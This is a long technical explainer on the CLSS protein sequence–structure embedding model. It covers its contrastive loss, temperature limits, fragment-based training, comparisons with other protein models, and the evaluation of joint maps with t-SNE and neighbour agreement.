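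The paper's loss formula only requires the model to find the right structure for each sequence. CLIP has a loss for each direction, one for finding the right caption for each image and one for finding the right image for each caption, and averages the two. *CCPL* also has a loss for each direction. It isn't clear which version the released CLSS models used, because their model card on Hugging Face calls the objective "CLIP-style", which would normally mean both directions.

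In the example the choice hardly matters, because the loss along the columns is 0.50, but it could matter for searches that start from a structure. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row leaves the row's probabilities unchanged, so a one-directional loss wouldn't penalize a sequence for being a little too similar to every structure. That sequence would then turn up in searches where it doesn't belong. The team's tests of the finished model include searches from structures, so a serious fault of this kind would have lowered the scores on those searches.

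### What the temperature does

Because the embeddings have length 1, the softmax inputs lie between −1/τ and 1/τ. A high temperature (τ) narrows this range, so the probabilities stay nearly equal however good the embeddings are. The lowest loss that any model could reach therefore depends on τ. Yanai and colleagues do not give this limit, but it can be calculated from their formula and the minibatch size, as shown below.

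The penalty for one row is ln(1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ/τ)), where the sum runs over the 179 wrong structures and the gap gⱼ is the right dot product minus the j-th wrong one. For a given average gap, the sum is smallest when all the gaps are equal, because the exponential function curves upwards. The same argument applies across rows, so the loss is at least ln(1 + 179 · exp(−g/τ)), where g is the average gap in the whole table.

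It remains to find the largest possible g. The best case is that every sequence lies exactly on its own structure, so that all the matching dot products are 1. The others would ideally be very negative, but 180 vectors can't all point away from each other. Add the 180 vectors up. The squared length of the sum can't be negative, and it equals 180 (each vector's dot product with itself) plus the 180 × 179 dot products between different vectors. The average of the latter is therefore at least −1/179, or about −0.0056. So g is at most 1.0056, and

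L ≥ ln(1 + 179 · exp(−1.0056/τ)).

Guessing gives ln(180) = 5.19 at any temperature. For the four temperatures that the team tried, the limits are these:

| Temperature τ | Lowest possible loss | Probability of the right structure at that loss | Share of the possible gain from a two-point map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.69 | 0.9% | 76% |
| 1 | 4.20 | 1.5% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 4.0% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 24% | 18% |

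A loss of 4.3 would thus be close to perfect at τ = 1 but very poor at τ = 0.25, so the losses of models with different temperatures can't be meaningfully compared. The limits are also slightly too low for CLSS, because 180 vectors need more than 32 dimensions to be equally far from one another. If the vectors were scattered at random over the 32-dimensional sphere, with each sequence's vector identical to that of its structure, the loss at τ = 0.25 would be about 1.65.

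The last column is for an almost useless map, in which 90 of the domains, sequences and structures alike, sit at one point and the other 90 at the opposite point. This map separates the domains into two halves but doesn't distinguish them any further. At τ = 2, it would still achieve about three quarters of the possible reduction in loss, from 5.19 to 4.81 when the limit is 4.69. At τ = 0.25, it would achieve less than a fifth. Training at a high temperature therefore does little to encourage finer distinctions.

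This is because the temperature τ determines how the push on a sequence is divided among the wrong structures. In the example, the myoglobin sequence has a dot product of 0.7 with the leghaemoglobin structure and −0.1 with the antibody structure, a difference of 0.8. The push away from leghaemoglobin is therefore exp(0.8/τ) times as strong as the push away from the antibody. This factor is 1.5 at τ = 2, 2.2 at τ = 1, 5 at τ = 0.5 and 25 at τ = 0.25. At a low temperature, most of the training goes into separating domains that are easy to confuse.

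### Relatives in the same minibatch

The domains that are easiest to confuse are often relatives. For each sequence, the loss counts every structure except one as wrong, so in the example it pushes the myoglobin sequence away from the structure of another globin. Machine learning researchers call such a case a false negative. *CCPL* states the assumption that a structure known to match one sequence probably doesn't match the others. This is wrong for relatives with the same fold, which should end up as neighbours on the map.

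The seriousness of the problem depends on how often related domains appear in the same minibatch. A domain whose group makes up a fraction f of the data shares an average minibatch with 179 × f relatives. One of the larger groups is the major facilitator superfamily, whose members carry small molecules across cell membranes. Schaeffer and colleagues count 9,981 of its domains among the 746,349 predicted ones. If the group is equally common among the measured structures, f is 1.3 percent, and if it were absent from them, f would be 0.6 percent. A domain from this group would therefore share an average minibatch with roughly one to two and a half relatives.

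A domain from a small group has far fewer relatives in its minibatch. The predicted domains from eukaryotes alone fall into 2,485 H-groups. If all domains were spread evenly over that many groups, each would have a relative in about one minibatch in 14. Real groups are very unequal in size, which raises the average, but for most groups relatives should still be a small minority of the 179 wrong structures. The modest minibatch size also limits the number of relatives. In a batch of 32,768, the size CLIP used, a domain from the transporter group would have at least 200.

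Looser resemblances are much more common. All-α domains make up 31 percent of the predicted set, so each one shares a minibatch with about 55 others. Yet they end up in the same part of the finished map.

Part of the explanation lies in the pull and push on each sequence. Suppose that the two globin structures had exactly the same embedding, so that t₁ = t₂. The direction in which training moves the myoglobin sequence is then

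(1 − p₁₁) t₁ − p₁₂ t₂ − p₁₃ t₃ = p₁₃ (t₁ − t₃),

because the three probabilities add up to 1. The push from the relative cancels part of the pull but can't reverse it. What remains moves the sequence towards the place that the two globin structures share, and away from the antibody. The same holds for the leghaemoglobin sequence, so both sequences end up in the same place. The model can't tell which of the two structures is the right one and pays a penalty of at least ln(2) = 0.69 in each of these rows, but the false negative hasn't separated the family.

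This argument depends on the structures of relatives staying close together. The frozen encoder helps because ESM3 gives similar averages for similar shapes, and training can't change that. Let x₁ and x₂ be the averages for two relatives, and W the linear layer's weight matrix. Before scaling, the two outputs differ by W(x₁ − x₂). To drive them apart, W would have to magnify the small differences between relatives, but it has only 32 outputs, which are needed mainly to separate the far more numerous unrelated domains. The same W also applies to every domain in the data, so training can't adjust it for one family alone.

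The sequence encoder could memorise individual domains much more easily, because it has 35 million parameters and passes through the data 80 times. But it started from weights that already gave related sequences similar embeddings, as in the comparison of the two zebrafish species. Small changes in its input also usually lead to small changes in its output, and it is trained to match structure embeddings that are themselves close together.

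There are good reasons to expect families to stay grouped together during training, but this is not guaranteed. False negatives probably spread relatives out somewhat, and more so at a low temperature. Other teams avoid the problem by using an existing classification to decide which domains count as a match. If the CLSS team had done that with ECOD or CATH, comparing the finished map with the same database would not have been an independent test.

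### Trials of embedding size and temperature

The team trained versions of CLSS with embeddings of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, and with temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. To compare these versions, they measured the distance between the sequence and structure embeddings of each of the 50,000 validation domains, and checked whether each domain has the same nearest neighbours among the sequence embeddings as among the structure embeddings. Yanai and colleagues call a space coherent if the neighbours match.

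Larger embeddings placed a domain's sequence and structure slightly further apart. The neighbourhoods were most coherent with 32 numbers, and the team chose that size. The paper doesn't explain the peak. It may occur because 8 numbers leave little room to keep unrelated domains apart, while 128 leave room for the sequence and structure embeddings to each include features that the other can't reproduce. Smaller embeddings also take less storage. At four bytes per number, the 1.8 million domains in the public viewer need about 230 megabytes with 32 numbers each, compared with 11 gigabytes for the 1,536 averages from ESM3.

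A higher temperature brought the sequence and the structure of a domain closer together, most noticeably when the model received whole sequences, but it made the neighbourhoods less coherent. Both effects are possible because whether the sequence and structure share neighbours depends on how far apart they are relative to the distances between domains. If a domain's sequence and structure are 0.3 apart and other domains are much further away, the two will have much the same neighbours. If they are only 0.1 apart but a dozen other domains lie within 0.05 of each, their lists of neighbours may have little in common.

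The limits calculated above suggest why a high temperature leads to the second situation. At τ = 1, the right structure can never get a probability above 1.5 percent, so the pull towards it stays almost at full strength however close the pair already is. The push away from similar domains is hardly stronger than the push away from very different ones, and bunching domains together raises the loss only slightly. A small distance between sequence and structure is therefore weak evidence on its own of a good joint space, because bunching can also produce it.

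The released models probably use a low temperature, since the neighbourhoods became less coherent as the temperature rose. The main text of the paper does not give the value, and neither version of the model card does. The earlier card, on Hugging Face, lists one file for each of the five embedding sizes. The updated card, copied in AlphaNeural's *CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure)*, lists CLSS-full and CLSS-sub instead. The lowest temperature tested was 0.25, and a lower one might work better. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training along with the other parameters.

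## Training on fragments of proteins

During training, the sequence encoder in CLSS-full received whole domain sequences, while the one in CLSS-sub received random segments of them, each still paired with the structure of the whole domain. Yanai and colleagues trained CLSS-sub this way because short segments may preserve traces of how the first domains arose.

### Why short segments matter

A domain of 100 residues is very unlikely to have arisen by chance in one step. According to *Origin of a folded repeat protein from an intrinsically disordered ancestor*, the overwhelming majority of random chains don't seem to fold. Alva, Söding and Lupas (2015) write in *A vocabulary of ancient peptides at the origin of folded proteins* that no known process outside living things makes chains of more than 5 to 10 residues. Even if a useful long chain had formed, nothing would have copied it.

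They propose instead that proteins began as short chains, or peptides, in an "RNA world", a hypothetical early stage of life in which RNA both stored genetic information and catalysed reactions. Peptides could have helped by stabilising the RNA and by holding metals and small molecules. Some later grew by repetition, fusion and the addition of new residues, until they could fold without RNA's support. If this is right, some domains with different folds should still share short segments whose sequences are more similar than expected by chance.

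### Searches for shared segments

Alva and colleagues looked for such segments in 9,452 domains from SCOPe, an extended version of SCOP, filtered so that no two shared more than 30 percent sequence identity. They compared the domains' sequence profiles with the program HHsearch, then compared the structures of the matching parts. They accepted a match between different folds only if it had an HHsearch probability of at least 70 percent and a TM-score of at least 0.5. The TM-score measures structural similarity from 0 to 1, and random pairs score below about 0.3. Fewer than one in 2,000 matches between folds met both criteria.

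The team sorted these matches into 65 groups and discarded 25, mostly because the folds were similar overall. The remaining 40 fragments are 9 to 38 residues long, with a median of 24, and occur in 130 of SCOPe's 1,194 folds. Thirteen of them touch DNA or RNA, compared with only 2 in a reference set of 40 common structural motifs, which fits the idea of an RNA world. The team found no domains that combine several different fragments, though it had expected many. Instead, 14 of the fragments form folds by repeating.

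The other main studies come from groups that include members of the CLSS team. In *Complex evolutionary footprints revealed in an analysis of reused protein segments*, Nepomnyachiy, Ben-Tal and Kolodny (2017) asked whether the domain is the basic unit of reuse in evolution. They aligned ECOD domains all against all and searched the largest connected set, 15,016 domains, for "themes", segments that recur with similar sequence and structure. They found that 19 percent of the domains contained a theme of at least 61 residues, and 50 percent contained one of at least 35. In a second data set, of whole protein chains, they varied the minimum length from 35 to 200 residues and saw no distinct change around 100, the typical length of a domain.

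Some of this increase is expected, because a lower minimum length admits short themes without excluding long ones. The lack of a plateau below 100 residues is more informative, but it could have a cause other than the reuse of smaller parts. If two domains descend from one ancestor and have diverged everywhere except in the middle, only the middle will count as a theme, even though the whole domain was copied. Themes that occur in unrelated domains are therefore the best evidence that smaller parts were reused. Of the 862 themes found in more than five domains each, 84 occur in two or more X-groups.

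For *Bridging Themes* (2021), Kolodny, Ben-Tal and two colleagues searched for segments of this kind. They used about 12,700 themes from the earlier work as queries to search some 43,000 ECOD domains for matches in different X-groups. They then aligned the parts of the chain before and after each match to check that the similarity was confined to the segment. This gave 525 pairs of domains across 73 X-groups, whose shared segments average 49 residues and 30 percent sequence identity. The search also found an artificial protein that other researchers had built by joining parts of two different folds, which is a useful check that the method detects real transfers.

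The results overlap surprisingly little with the Tübingen group's list of 40 fragments. Together the two sets cover 100 X-groups, but they share only 17 X-groups and three links between X-groups. Much of the difference arises because *Bridging Themes* required longer segments and used a different classification. Even so, both lists must be far from complete.

### Common descent or convergence

The segments may instead have become similar independently. This is harder to rule out for short segments, which also match by chance more often. Suppose two unrelated sequences agree at each position with a probability of 6 percent. The probability that at least a quarter of the positions agree is about 2 in 100 billion for 120 residues, but about 1 in 400 for 24 residues. A search through millions of pairs of 24-residue segments would therefore find many such matches. To reduce this risk, the studies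 compare profiles instead of single sequences and set strict thresholds.

Convergence could also happen because a particular shape requires particular amino acids. Alva and colleagues tested this by looking for the shapes of their fragments elsewhere in SCOPe. For 36 of the 40, they found the same shape in another superfamily with no detectable sequence similarity, so the shape alone doesn't dictate the sequence. Nepomnyachiy and colleagues compared 75 segments with similar shapes, each made of a helix, strand, helix and strand in that order. Sequences were much less similar between themes than within them. Some difference was inevitable because the themes were partly defined by sequence similarity, but the comparison shows that a shared shape doesn't by itself produce sequences as similar as those within a theme.

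Neither test excludes convergence due to function. For instance, many proteins transfer electrons using an iron–sulphur cluster, a small group of iron and sulphur atoms, and a protein needs cysteines at suitable distances to hold one. Two proteins could acquire the same pattern of cysteines independently. *Bridging Themes* counters that domains with such clusters occur in at least 16 X-groups, but only a few of these share a segment. This makes convergence less likely as a general explanation, though it could still explain some pairs. Kolodny's group considers most of the 525 similarities real but doesn't vouch for each one.

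Even if two domains share a segment through common descent, the segment may be older than both domains, which grew around it separately, or it may have been copied from one finished domain into another much later. Only in the first case would the segment date from before domains existed, and *Bridging Themes* does not determine which history applies to any given pair.

### The β-α-β fragment

The most ambitious claim of this kind concerns two of the largest and oldest groups of enzymes, the P-loop NTPases and the Rossmann enzymes. P-loop NTPases mostly transfer phosphate groups from ATP and similar molecules, while Rossmann enzymes mostly use NAD(P). ECOD puts them in separate X-groups, 2004 and 2003. Longo, Jabłońska and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the emergence of P-Loop NTPase and Rossmann enzymes* that both probably evolved from one fragment made of a strand, a helix and another strand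 (β-α-β).

Rossmann enzymes and P-loop NTPases both have a sheet of strands between layers of helices, and both hold phosphate in a glycine-rich loop between the first strand and the first helix. Both also have an acidic residue, usually aspartate, at the tip of a nearby strand. This residue holds the sugar part of the cofactor in Rossmann enzymes, but helps hold a metal ion in P-loop NTPases. The strand that carries it is normally the second in the chain in Rossmann enzymes and the third or fourth in P-loop NTPases.

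The team searched for themes that match both Rossmann and P-loop domains and found 267. All of them matched the same P-loop domain, from the bacterial enzyme HPr kinase. After removing redundant matches, the team had 57 Rossmann domains that share a segment with it. In 51 of these, the segment covers the β-α-β region. HPr kinase is an unusual P-loop NTPase because its aspartate is on the second strand, as in Rossmann enzymes. ECOD also places it in a side branch with three families, while the main branch has 196.

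The sequence evidence thus depends entirely on one atypical domain. HPr kinase may have preserved an ancestral arrangement that its relatives lost, or it may have come to resemble Rossmann enzymes independently. Longo and colleagues support the first view with the structure of tubulin, a Rossmann protein that holds GTP the way P-loop NTPases do. Tubulin's aspartate helps bind a metal ion, so the same residue can evidently switch from one function to the other. They also point out that some related enzymes bind phosphate at the fourth helix instead of the first, so binding at the first helix isn't physically necessary.

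But they also note that a glycine-rich loop at the start of a helix is essentially the only way for a short, simple peptide to bind phosphate, which is a strong reason to expect convergence. They conclude that both groups probably began with a β-α-β fragment, perhaps the same one, but don't rule out two separate origins. The case for common descent is stronger within the Rossmann group. Laurino, Tóth-Petróczy and colleagues (2016), in *An Ancient Fingerprint Indicates the Common Ancestry of Rossmann-Fold Enzymes*, found the same distinctive contact between the acidic residue and the sugar in enzymes that use different cofactors.

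### How CLSS-sub samples its fragments

None of these segments went into the training of CLSS-sub. Each time a domain comes up in training, the program cuts a new piece at random from its sequence. If L is the length of the domain and m the minimum length of a piece, the program makes two draws:

1. It draws a starting point s between 0 and L − m, with every value equally likely.
2. It draws a length between m and L − s, again with every value equally likely, so that the piece never runs past the end of the domain.

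The contrastive loss then treats the structure of the whole domain as the correct match for the fragment. Fragments are at least 10 residues long, according to the developers' PyPI page, which is consistent with the "r10" in the model file names on Hugging Face.

Using the whole structure makes sense because a piece of 10 or 20 residues often has no stable shape of its own. It also means that training pulls two pieces from opposite ends of a domain towards the same point, even though they may have no residues in common. The network therefore has to learn to infer from a piece what kind of domain it came from.

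Most pieces are short because the program draws the starting point before the length. Yanai and colleagues don't report the distribution of lengths, but it can be calculated from their procedure. For a domain of 100 residues and a minimum length of 10, the starting point s is 45 on average, and the average length for a given s is (10 + 100 − s)/2. The overall average is (110 − 45)/2 = 32.5 residues, about a third of the domain. For a domain of L residues and a minimum length of m, it is (L + 3m)/4. In the 100-residue example, 0.83 percent of the pieces have at least 90 residues. If the program drew the length first and then a starting point that fits, the average would be 55 residues, and 12 percent of the pieces would have at least 90.

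Over 80 epochs, about half of all 100-residue domains would never appear in a piece of 90 residues or more, and only about one in 100 would ever appear whole. CLSS-sub is therefore rarely trained on whole sequences, which may be one reason it does worse than CLSS-full at matching them to structures and predicting their labels. Another possible reason is that placing fragments is a harder task, and a network with 35 million parameters may have to lose some accuracy on whole sequences to do it. Training on a mixture of pieces and whole sequences would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the published trials don't include such a test.

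The procedure also samples the end of the chain more often than the beginning. In the same example, the tenth residue from the start is in 11 percent of the pieces, and the tenth from the end is in 35 percent. A piece must start at or before a residue to include it, and early residues have fewer such starting points. This is a slight disadvantage for studying the β-α-β fragment, which usually lies near the start of its domain.

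### Trials of the minimum length

The team trained versions with minimum lengths of 1, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 residues, and one version on whole sequences only. They compared the versions on the 50,000 validation domains.

When the minimum fragment length was shorter, the model placed fragments much closer to the sequence and structure of their own domain, but placed whole sequences slightly further from their structures. The neighbourhoods of whole sequences and structures also became less coherent. Training on whole sequences alone gave the closest and most coherent match between sequence and structure, but placed fragments much further from their domains. No version did best at both, which is why there are two models.

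By the formula above, raising the minimum from 1 to 30 raises the average piece of a 100-residue domain only from 26 to 48 residues. Even with a minimum of 30, 1.4 percent of the draws cover nine tenths of the domain. The trials therefore leave a large gap between the longest minimum tested and whole sequences. A minimum of 50 or 70 might have kept more of the accuracy on whole sequences, but the model would not have been trained on pieces as short as the ancient peptides that Alva and colleagues describe. A minimum of 10 covers nearly the full range of those peptides' lengths.

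### Placing fragments of 20 to 60 residues

To test the finished models, Yanai and colleagues cut one random fragment of 20 to 60 residues from each domain in their test sets and gave every model the same fragments. The main test set contained 31,696 domains from the 109 largest X-groups in ECOD. The team tested both versions of CLSS, ESM3, and two other models that accept sequences and structures, ProstT5 and ProTrek. ProstT5 learned from the two kinds of input separately, while ProTrek learned to match sequences, structures and written descriptions. For each model, they drew a joint t-SNE map of all the fragments, whole sequences and structures.

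CLSS-sub's map of the fragments was broadly similar to the map of the whole domains, with the same architectures in the same areas. With the other four models, the fragments formed a separate region with no clear order. The same difference appeared in the distances between embeddings, which don't depend on t-SNE. In CLSS-sub, two fragments were on average further apart when their domains were more distantly related in the ECOD classification. The other models' distances showed no such useful pattern.

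The comparison with ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek is one-sided, because those models were not trained to match a fragment with a whole domain. CLSS-full is a better control because it has the same design as CLSS-sub and was trained on the same domains. Its failure on fragments is good evidence that training on fragments explains the difference between the two models.

The test is less informative about unfamiliar proteins. The 950,000 training domains were a random sample of roughly half of ECOD, so CLSS-sub had probably trained on about half of the test domains, and on close relatives of many others. Its training data may have included much of a test fragment, in overlapping pieces of the same domain. The team did not compare CLSS-sub with an ordinary profile search, which can also trace many fragments of 40 or 50 residues to their families. The results therefore show that fragments of known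 kinds of domains can be placed on the same map as whole domains, but not that CLSS-sub finds relationships that a profile search would miss.

### Where the fragments go astray

Some fragments land far from their own domain even in CLSS-sub. This happens mostly in architectures that contain both helices and strands, especially α/β barrels, three-layered α/β sandwiches and the groups that mix α/β with α+β. Yanai and colleagues suggest that α/β folds share many similar fragments, so a short piece contains little information about the domain around it. This agrees with the 2014 network of shared segments, in which most α/β domains formed one large region.

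The training objective would produce errors of this kind. Suppose the same piece occurs in two domains whose structure embeddings have a dot product of 0, which puts them 1.41 apart. Some training steps pull the piece's embedding towards one structure, and the rest pull it towards the other. If both domains come up equally often and other domains have no effect, the best position for the piece's embedding is halfway between the two structures, 0.77 from each. Real shared segments are seldom identical, so the network may be able to use their differences to distinguish the domains. But the more alike the segments are, the closer their embeddings should be to this midpoint.

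Domain size may also contribute. An α/β barrel typically has around 250 residues, so a 40-residue piece is 16 percent of it, compared with 40 percent of a 100-residue domain. Comparing pieces that cover equal shares of their domains would show how much of the problem is due to size.

If shared fragments are the main cause, a fragment far from its own domain isn't always a mistake, because a segment that belongs to several folds has no single correct place. But this makes the fragment's position hard to interpret. P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes are both three-layered α/β sandwiches, so the β-α-β fragment comes from one of the architectures in which CLSS-sub most often misplaces short fragments.

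## Whether sequence and structure land in the same place

CLSS works as a joint map only if a domain's sequence and structure get nearly the same position and have the same neighbours. Yanai and colleagues tested this and compared CLSS with ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek, the same models as in the test on fragments.

### How the other models combine the two kinds of data

ESM3 converts sequence, structure and descriptions of function into tokens (symbols from a fixed list) and processes them all in one Transformer. In *A tri-modal contrastive learning framework for protein representation learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe its training as masked prediction, in which tokens of all three kinds are hidden at random and the network predicts them. The network therefore has to learn how sequence and structure constrain each other, but the training penalty doesn't require it to represent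 a sequence and its structure by the same internal numbers. In the comparison with CLSS, ESM3 received one kind of data at a time, with the other tokens missing. Because the same kinds are missing for every residue, this information can easily remain after averaging and increase the distance between the two sets of embeddings.

ProstT5 translates between amino acid sequence and structure. It writes structure in an alphabet called 3Di, whose twenty letters each describe how a residue is positioned relative to a nearby residue in space, so a structure becomes a string as long as the sequence. According to *Bilingual language model for protein sequence and structure*, ProstT5's developers started from ProtT5, which had learned to restore corrupted stretches in more than two billion protein sequences. They added the 3Di letters to its vocabulary and trained it to translate in both directions,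 with a marker at the start of the input to indicate the direction. To translate well, the model needs to connect sequence and structure, but it can still represent them in different regions of its embedding space.

Only ProTrek was meant to put sequence and structure in one space. *A trimodal protein language model enables advanced protein searches* (Su, He and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a search engine for sequences, structures and written descriptions of function, in which a query of any kind can find results of any kind. Their server holds embeddings for more than five billion proteins. ProTrek has one encoder for each kind of data, and its developers, who publish as westlake-repl, write in the model card that they applied a contrastive loss to each of the three pairings, as in CLIP. The structure encoder reads 3Di letters, and each embedding has 1,024 numbers. The sequence encoder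 in a small version has the same 12-layer ESM-2 design as the one in CLSS, but Yanai and colleagues tested a version with 930 million parameters.

Other teams published related models in 2026. ProteinAligner, by Zhang and colleagues, also covers sequence, structure and text. It matches structures and texts to sequences but not directly to each other, so a protein can go into the training data even if its structure or description is missing. The data contained 133,726 pairs of sequence and structure, about a seventh as many as CLSS had, but all the structures were measured. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on practical predictions, such as which mutations cause disease, and a model can do well on those without placing a protein's sequence next to its structure.

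ProtAlign is closer to CLSS in its aim. In *PROTALIGN*, Ranganath, Sami and colleagues (2026) matched ESM-2 embeddings with those of ProteinMPNN, a network that reads protein structures. They replaced plain averaging with a layer that learns how much weight to give each residue. For 215 test sequences, the right structure was the closest one in 42.7 percent of cases and among the closest five in 99.1 percent. Random guessing would give about 0.5 and 2.3 percent. The gap between the two scores probably comes from near-copies in the data, which make picking the exact partner partly luck, since the one cluster they show in detail consists of four almost identical sequences. The test therefore shows that ProtAlign finds the right family, but in a much smaller collection than those used to test CLSS.

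In the largest project, Biohub (2026) trained a language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. It was released on 27 May 2026 with ESMFold2, which turns ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures, and the ESM Atlas, which organises 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures by relationships that ESMC learned. Biohub gives the example of evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes from distant branches of life. Yanai and colleagues did not include ESMC in their comparison. Because it models sequences alone, it couldn't have been used to test whether sequence and structure coincide, but it would have been a stronger baseline than ESM-2 in the tests of how well sequence embeddings predict a domain's label.

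### What t-SNE keeps and what it distorts

To see whether the two kinds of embeddings coincide, Yanai and colleagues drew them on flat maps with t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. The method turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, then the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

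p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all points except i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The program sets it so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which was 30 for the CLSS maps. In a crowded region σᵢ is small, and in a sparse one it is large.

The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results so that all pairs add up to 1, which gives one value pᵢⱼ per pair. For each pair on the flat map, it computes a value qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + eᵢⱼ²), where eᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points on the map. It then moves the points, in 1,000 steps for the CLSS maps, to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Placing close neighbours far apart on the map increases this mismatch more than placing distant points close together.

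Close neighbours therefore mostly stay close, but long distances lose their meaning. A point 3σᵢ away from i has 0.011 times the weight of a point in the same place as i, and one 6σᵢ away has 0.000000015 times the weight. Points further away also have almost no weight, so the map can't show whether two clusters are moderately different or have nothing in common. Cluster sizes on the map are also unreliable, because the adjustable width evens out crowded and sparse regions. A region that is continuous in the original space may break into islands, and a different starting arrangement can put the islands in different places. Yanai and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction to two dimensions may distort relationships, and suggest trying other perplexities or another method, such as UMAP.

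### The joint maps

The team drew two maps for each model. One showed the 31,696 ECOD domains also used to test fragments, and the other showed 34,653 domains from CATH's S40 set, in which no two sequences are more than about 40 percent identical. Each domain appeared three times, as a structure, a sequence and a fragment, which gave 95,088 and 103,959 points. The team put all the points for each map through a single t-SNE run, because separate runs would have produced unrelated coordinates and made any overlap meaningless.

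In both versions of CLSS, sequences and structures formed nearly identical maps. Domains with the same architecture lay close together, as did domains of the same structural class, such as all-β domains. In ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek, sequences and structures occupied separate regions. This separation is more surprising for ProTrek than for ESM3 and ProstT5, which were not trained to bring the two together.

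Yanai and colleagues conclude from ProTrek's map that the model organises sequences and structures differently. They argue that the separation is unlikely to be an artefact, because t-SNE has no information about which points are sequences. This is a good reason to think that the two sets are apart in the original space, but they could be apart and still be organised in the same way. If every point in a set were copied and shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the copies would be organised exactly like the originals. But if the shift were larger than about 6σ, hardly any point would have an effective neighbour in the other set, and t-SNE would draw two separate regions. The maps therefore can't distinguish a uniform shift from a real difference in organisation.

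The CLSS maps plot tens of thousands of points coloured by architecture, so a reader can see that all-β sequences lie where all-β structures lie, but not whether each domain's sequence has the same close neighbours as its structure.

### Counting shared neighbours

The team therefore measured the overlap of neighbourhoods in the full space, without t-SNE. They adapted two measures from work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on how similarly different networks represent the same things. SeqAgree starts from the sequence embedding of a domain q:

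1. Find the k sequence embeddings closest to it.
2. Find the k structure embeddings closest to the same point.
3. Count the domains that appear in both lists.

StrAgree does the same starting with the structure embedding of q. Dividing the count by k gives a percentage, which is averaged over all domains.

In an invented example with k = 5, the five sequences closest to myoglobin's sequence embedding belong to myoglobin itself, the α and β chains of haemoglobin, leghaemoglobin and neuroglobin. The five closest structures belong to myoglobin, the haemoglobin α chain, neuroglobin, cytoglobin and a light-harvesting protein from algae with a globin-like fold. Three domains are in both lists, so SeqAgree is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Myoglobin counts as its own neighbour in this measure, so a model that matched every sequence to its own structure but had no other neighbours in common between the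 two lists would score 20 percent at k = 5 and only 1 percent at k = 100.

The results, over the datasets and neighbourhood sizes that the team tried, were as follows:

| Model | SeqAgree and StrAgree |
|---|---|
| ProTrek | 31–42% |
| CLSS-sub | 35–71% |
| CLSS-full | 65–89% |

Two random lists of k domains out of N share on average a fraction k/N, which is 0.3 percent for 100 neighbours among the 31,696 ECOD domains. ProTrek's agreement is far above chance, so its two regions must share much of their organisation. CLSS-full is better still, with its lowest score well above ProTrek's highest. The ranges of ProTrek and CLSS-sub overlap, so the size of CLSS-sub's advantage depends heavily on the setting.

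The scores depend on k partly because protein families differ in size. For example, a family of ten domains might lie far from all others, with its sequences and structures in the right place but in random order within the family. At k = 5, each list is a random half of the family, and the lists share 2.5 domains on average, or 50 percent. At k = 10, both lists contain the whole family and agree perfectly. At k = 15, each list adds five random members of the next family, which also has ten domains, and the agreement falls to 12.5 out of 15, or 83 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. The dataset also affects the scores, because it determines how many relatives each domain has. A set without similar sequences, such as the one from CATH, leaves out many of the near-copies whose order is mostly noise.

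Agreement measures only whether the two encoders produce the same arrangement, so a map can score high without being good. A model that arranged domains by length alone would score nearly 100 percent, because a domain's sequence and structure have the same number of residues. Checking whether an arrangement makes biological sense requires outside information, such as the experts' classifications.

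The comparison favours CLSS in one respect: its developers trained it on domains as ECOD defines them, and the ECOD test set consists of such domains, many of them from the training data. ProTrek's developers built it to search for whole proteins with related functions. Testing on whole chains might narrow the difference, but CLSS's advantage on domains is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

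### The gap between modalities

ProTrek's separate regions resemble a well-known effect in models that learn from images and captions. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP puts all images in one region and all captions in another, although its training is meant to bring matching pairs together. The centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart. They found the same gap in models of video, medical images and amino acid sequences.

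Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the networks before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the cosine similarity between two embeddings (their dot product after scaling to length 1) was 0.99 on average. Different random weights produce different cones, so two encoders start out apart even if they receive the same data, and contrastive training then preserves the distance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to the training. In a simulation without these initial differences, there was still a gap after training.

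The contrastive loss does not directly penalise a gap between sequence and structure embeddings because it depends only on differences between dot products. Suppose every sequence embedding had the same extra component in an unused direction, and every structure embedding had the opposite one. All the dot products would fall by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the change. The only drawback is that the extra component takes up part of each vector's fixed length. If the centres are a distance h apart, the rest of each vector has a squared length of 1 − h²/4 instead of 1. For CLIP's gap of 0.82, this is 0.83, so all differences between right and wrong dot products shrink by 17 percent.

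The effect of a gap between sequence and structure embeddings on the training loss depends on the temperature. With minibatches of 180 and τ = 0.25, the lowest temperature in the CLSS trials, a gap as large as CLIP's would raise the lowest possible loss from 1.44 to 1.99, so training pushes strongly toward closing it. At 0.01, where CLIP's temperature ended up, the lowest possible loss is practically zero with or without the gap. *Semantic Compression via Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) likewise found in experiments that higher temperatures consistently narrowed the gap between modalities.

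ProTrek probably trained at a low temperature. The model card for its small version gives an example protein whose sequence and structure embeddings have a dot product of 38.8 after division by the temperature. If the embeddings have length 1, as in CLIP, their dot product can't exceed 1, so the temperature is at most 1/38.8, or about 0.026. That is about a tenth of the lowest value tried for CLSS. But a low temperature doesn't always leave sequence and structure embeddings separated. Ranganath and colleagues got their best results at 0.07, and their t-SNE plot shows sequences next to the corresponding structures after training.

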